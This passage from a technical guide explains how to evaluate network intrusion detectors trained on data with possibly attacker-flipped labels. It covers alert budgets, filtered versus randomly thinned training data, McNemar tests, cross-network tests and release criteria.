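A detector can raise its recall by raising more alerts, so recall figures are comparable only at the same number of false alarms. An alert budget is the number of false alarms that analysts can handle in a day, and they may have little time to spare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to 13, were true attacks.

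If a network carries a million benign flows a day and the budget is 100 false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate must stay below 0.01%. To show this by the same 3/n rule, the defender has to test the detector on 30,000 verified benign flows and get no false alarms. The defender sets each detector's alarm threshold to meet the budget on benign traffic from one period, then measures recall for every attack type on traffic from a different period.

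The false-alarm budget also needs checking on the second period. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) set a budget of ten false alarms a day, but one detector, with its threshold fixed in advance, averaged 11.0 and exceeded the budget in four of seven test environments. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) also finds that a threshold set on benign validation data does not necessarily produce a stable number of false alarms.

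Even when recall for a single attack type rises, the new detector may miss attacks of that type that the old one caught. Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026), in *STRAL*, tested a system that keeps updating a model for screening security alerts. On one stream, updating raised recall on important alerts from 36.11% to 40.29%. The updated model caught 3,000 alerts that the original had missed, but missed about 2,300 of the 5,800 that the original had caught. False alarms rose by 151%. A defender should therefore list the attacks that only one of the two detectors catches, and have an analyst look for a pattern among those the new detector misses.

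The same system has an optional acceptance rule that suits this purpose. It rejects an update if recall falls or false alarms rise on labelled past alerts, or if those alerts include fewer than 20 positive examples. Twenty is a low minimum, because a detector that catches all 20 test flows of an attack type could still have a true recall of only 86%. The rule also cannot guarantee results on new traffic. On another stream, it accepted updates that reduced false alarms from 522 to 471 but lost two earlier detections.

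### Separating the filter's effect from having less data

Deleting flagged flows changes the amount of data as well as its quality. To separate the two effects, the defender trains the same detector on the raw data, on the filtered data, and on a copy of the raw data with the same number of flows removed at random.

Li and colleagues made this comparison in 22 image experiments with wrong labels. Their filter flags images based on how each one would change the weights of an already trained network. Removing the flagged images raised accuracy by 11.6 points on average, while removing the same number of random images changed it by −1.7 to +1.8 points, so the gain came from which images they removed. They also ran the filter on correctly labeled images, where it removed at most 1.2% of them and changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

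Most of those image datasets have classes of equal size, but in the worked example only 8.0% of flows are labelled as attacks. All 3,600 flagged flows are labelled benign, so deleting them raises that share to 8.3%. This alone may make a detector report more attacks, so the random copy should also lose 3,600 benign-labelled flows. If the defender relabels flagged flows instead of deleting them, the defender can train a fourth detector without those flows to check whether the new labels helped.

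| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Filtered data beats both raw and thinned data | The filter removed harmful labels |
| Filtered and thinned data beat raw data equally | The gain comes from having fewer benign flows |
| All three give similar results | The filter missed the flips, or they did little harm |
| Filtered data does worse than both | The filter removed useful flows |

Removing flagged records can lower a model's measured performance. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, ran three filters on records of 870,514 apps. Deleting the flagged apps never improved the model, and performance fell further as more were deleted. However, the test labels came from the same unreliable record as the training labels, so the test would have penalized a model that had stopped repeating the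 errors. The comparison therefore needs test labels from the trusted set.

Small differences may be chance. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained each of their detectors five times from different random starting points and compared pairs with McNemar's test. If b flows are classified correctly only by one detector and c only by the other, then

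- test value = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the filtered detector catches 38 botnet flows that the raw one misses, and the raw one catches 12 that the filtered one misses, the statistic is 12.5, so the improvement is probably real. But the test treats flows as independent, and 38 near-copies from one tool are closer to a single observation. With many test flows, even trivial differences can be significant. Hakim and colleagues found significant differences in three of six pairs of detectors whose F1 scores were all 0.971 or 0.972.

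### Later traffic and a second network

A random test split contains the same machines and attack tools as the training data, so a detector can score well by recognising them. Testing on traffic recorded after the training period is closer to real use. The labels for this traffic need checking independently of the original labelling process, because an attacker may still control that process.

A detector can score much lower on a network it wasn't trained on. Hakim and colleagues trained four small detectors on traffic from one industrial network, and their F1 on that network was about 0.97. Without retraining, F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on a second network and between 0.09 and 0.13 on a third. The detectors relied heavily on broad categories of port number, and one of these categories appeared in 40.5% of attack traffic on the first network but less than 0.5% on the other two. The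 third network's data also lacked four of the 16 features, which may explain part of its lower score.

Flipped labels did not cause those detectors' low scores, so a low score on a second network does not show that filtering failed. Comparing the raw, filtered and thinned detectors on that network is more useful. If only the filtered detector gets worse, the filter may have removed varied traffic that helped the detector generalise.

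The test data should keep the network's natural share of attacks. On the third network, Hakim and colleagues measured an F1 between 0.39 and 0.53 with a more balanced sample, about four times the score on natural traffic. The defender also cannot always measure recall for each attack type, because a detector cannot assign traffic to a type that was absent from its training data. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026), for example, compares two datasets with almost no attack types in common. For absent types, the defender can measure only whether the detector reports an attack at all. Public datasets may also contain their own label errors, as CICIDS-2017 does.

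### Release, further review or rejection

The defender should set the minimum recall, the acceptable error rate and the alert budget before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to adjust these limits until the detector passes. The criteria below are a proposal based on the tests in this section.

| Test | Release | Further review | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the frozen data | Valid | | Invalid |
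| Planted flips | Recall above the minimum for random flips and for each attack type tried | Low recall for a type whose labels an independent source can check | Low recall for a type with no independent source |
| Audit of unflagged benign labels | Upper limit on the error rate is acceptable | A few unrelated errors, with the upper limit too high | Several errors from one source or attack type |
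| Recall per attack type, within the alert budget | Above the minimum, and no lower than with raw data | Fewer than 20 verified test flows, or results that vary between training runs | Clearly below the minimum or the raw-data result |
| False alarms on later traffic | Within budget every day | Over budget on some days | Over budget on most days |
| Second network | Filtered detector at least matches the raw one | Filtered detector does worse | |

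Release requires a pass on every test, and any one result in the last column is enough for rejection. The minimum recall is needed in addition to the comparison with the raw-data detector. If an attacker flipped almost all the labels of one attack type, both the raw and filtered detectors may miss that type, and the filtered one would look no worse than the raw one.

After a rejection, the operator keeps the previous detector running while analysts look for the source of the wrong labels. That detector should also pass the same recall test on the current trusted set, because it may have learned from flips that nobody noticed. For the same reason, the operator should keep several older versions of the data, including one from before any suspected account or label source had access.
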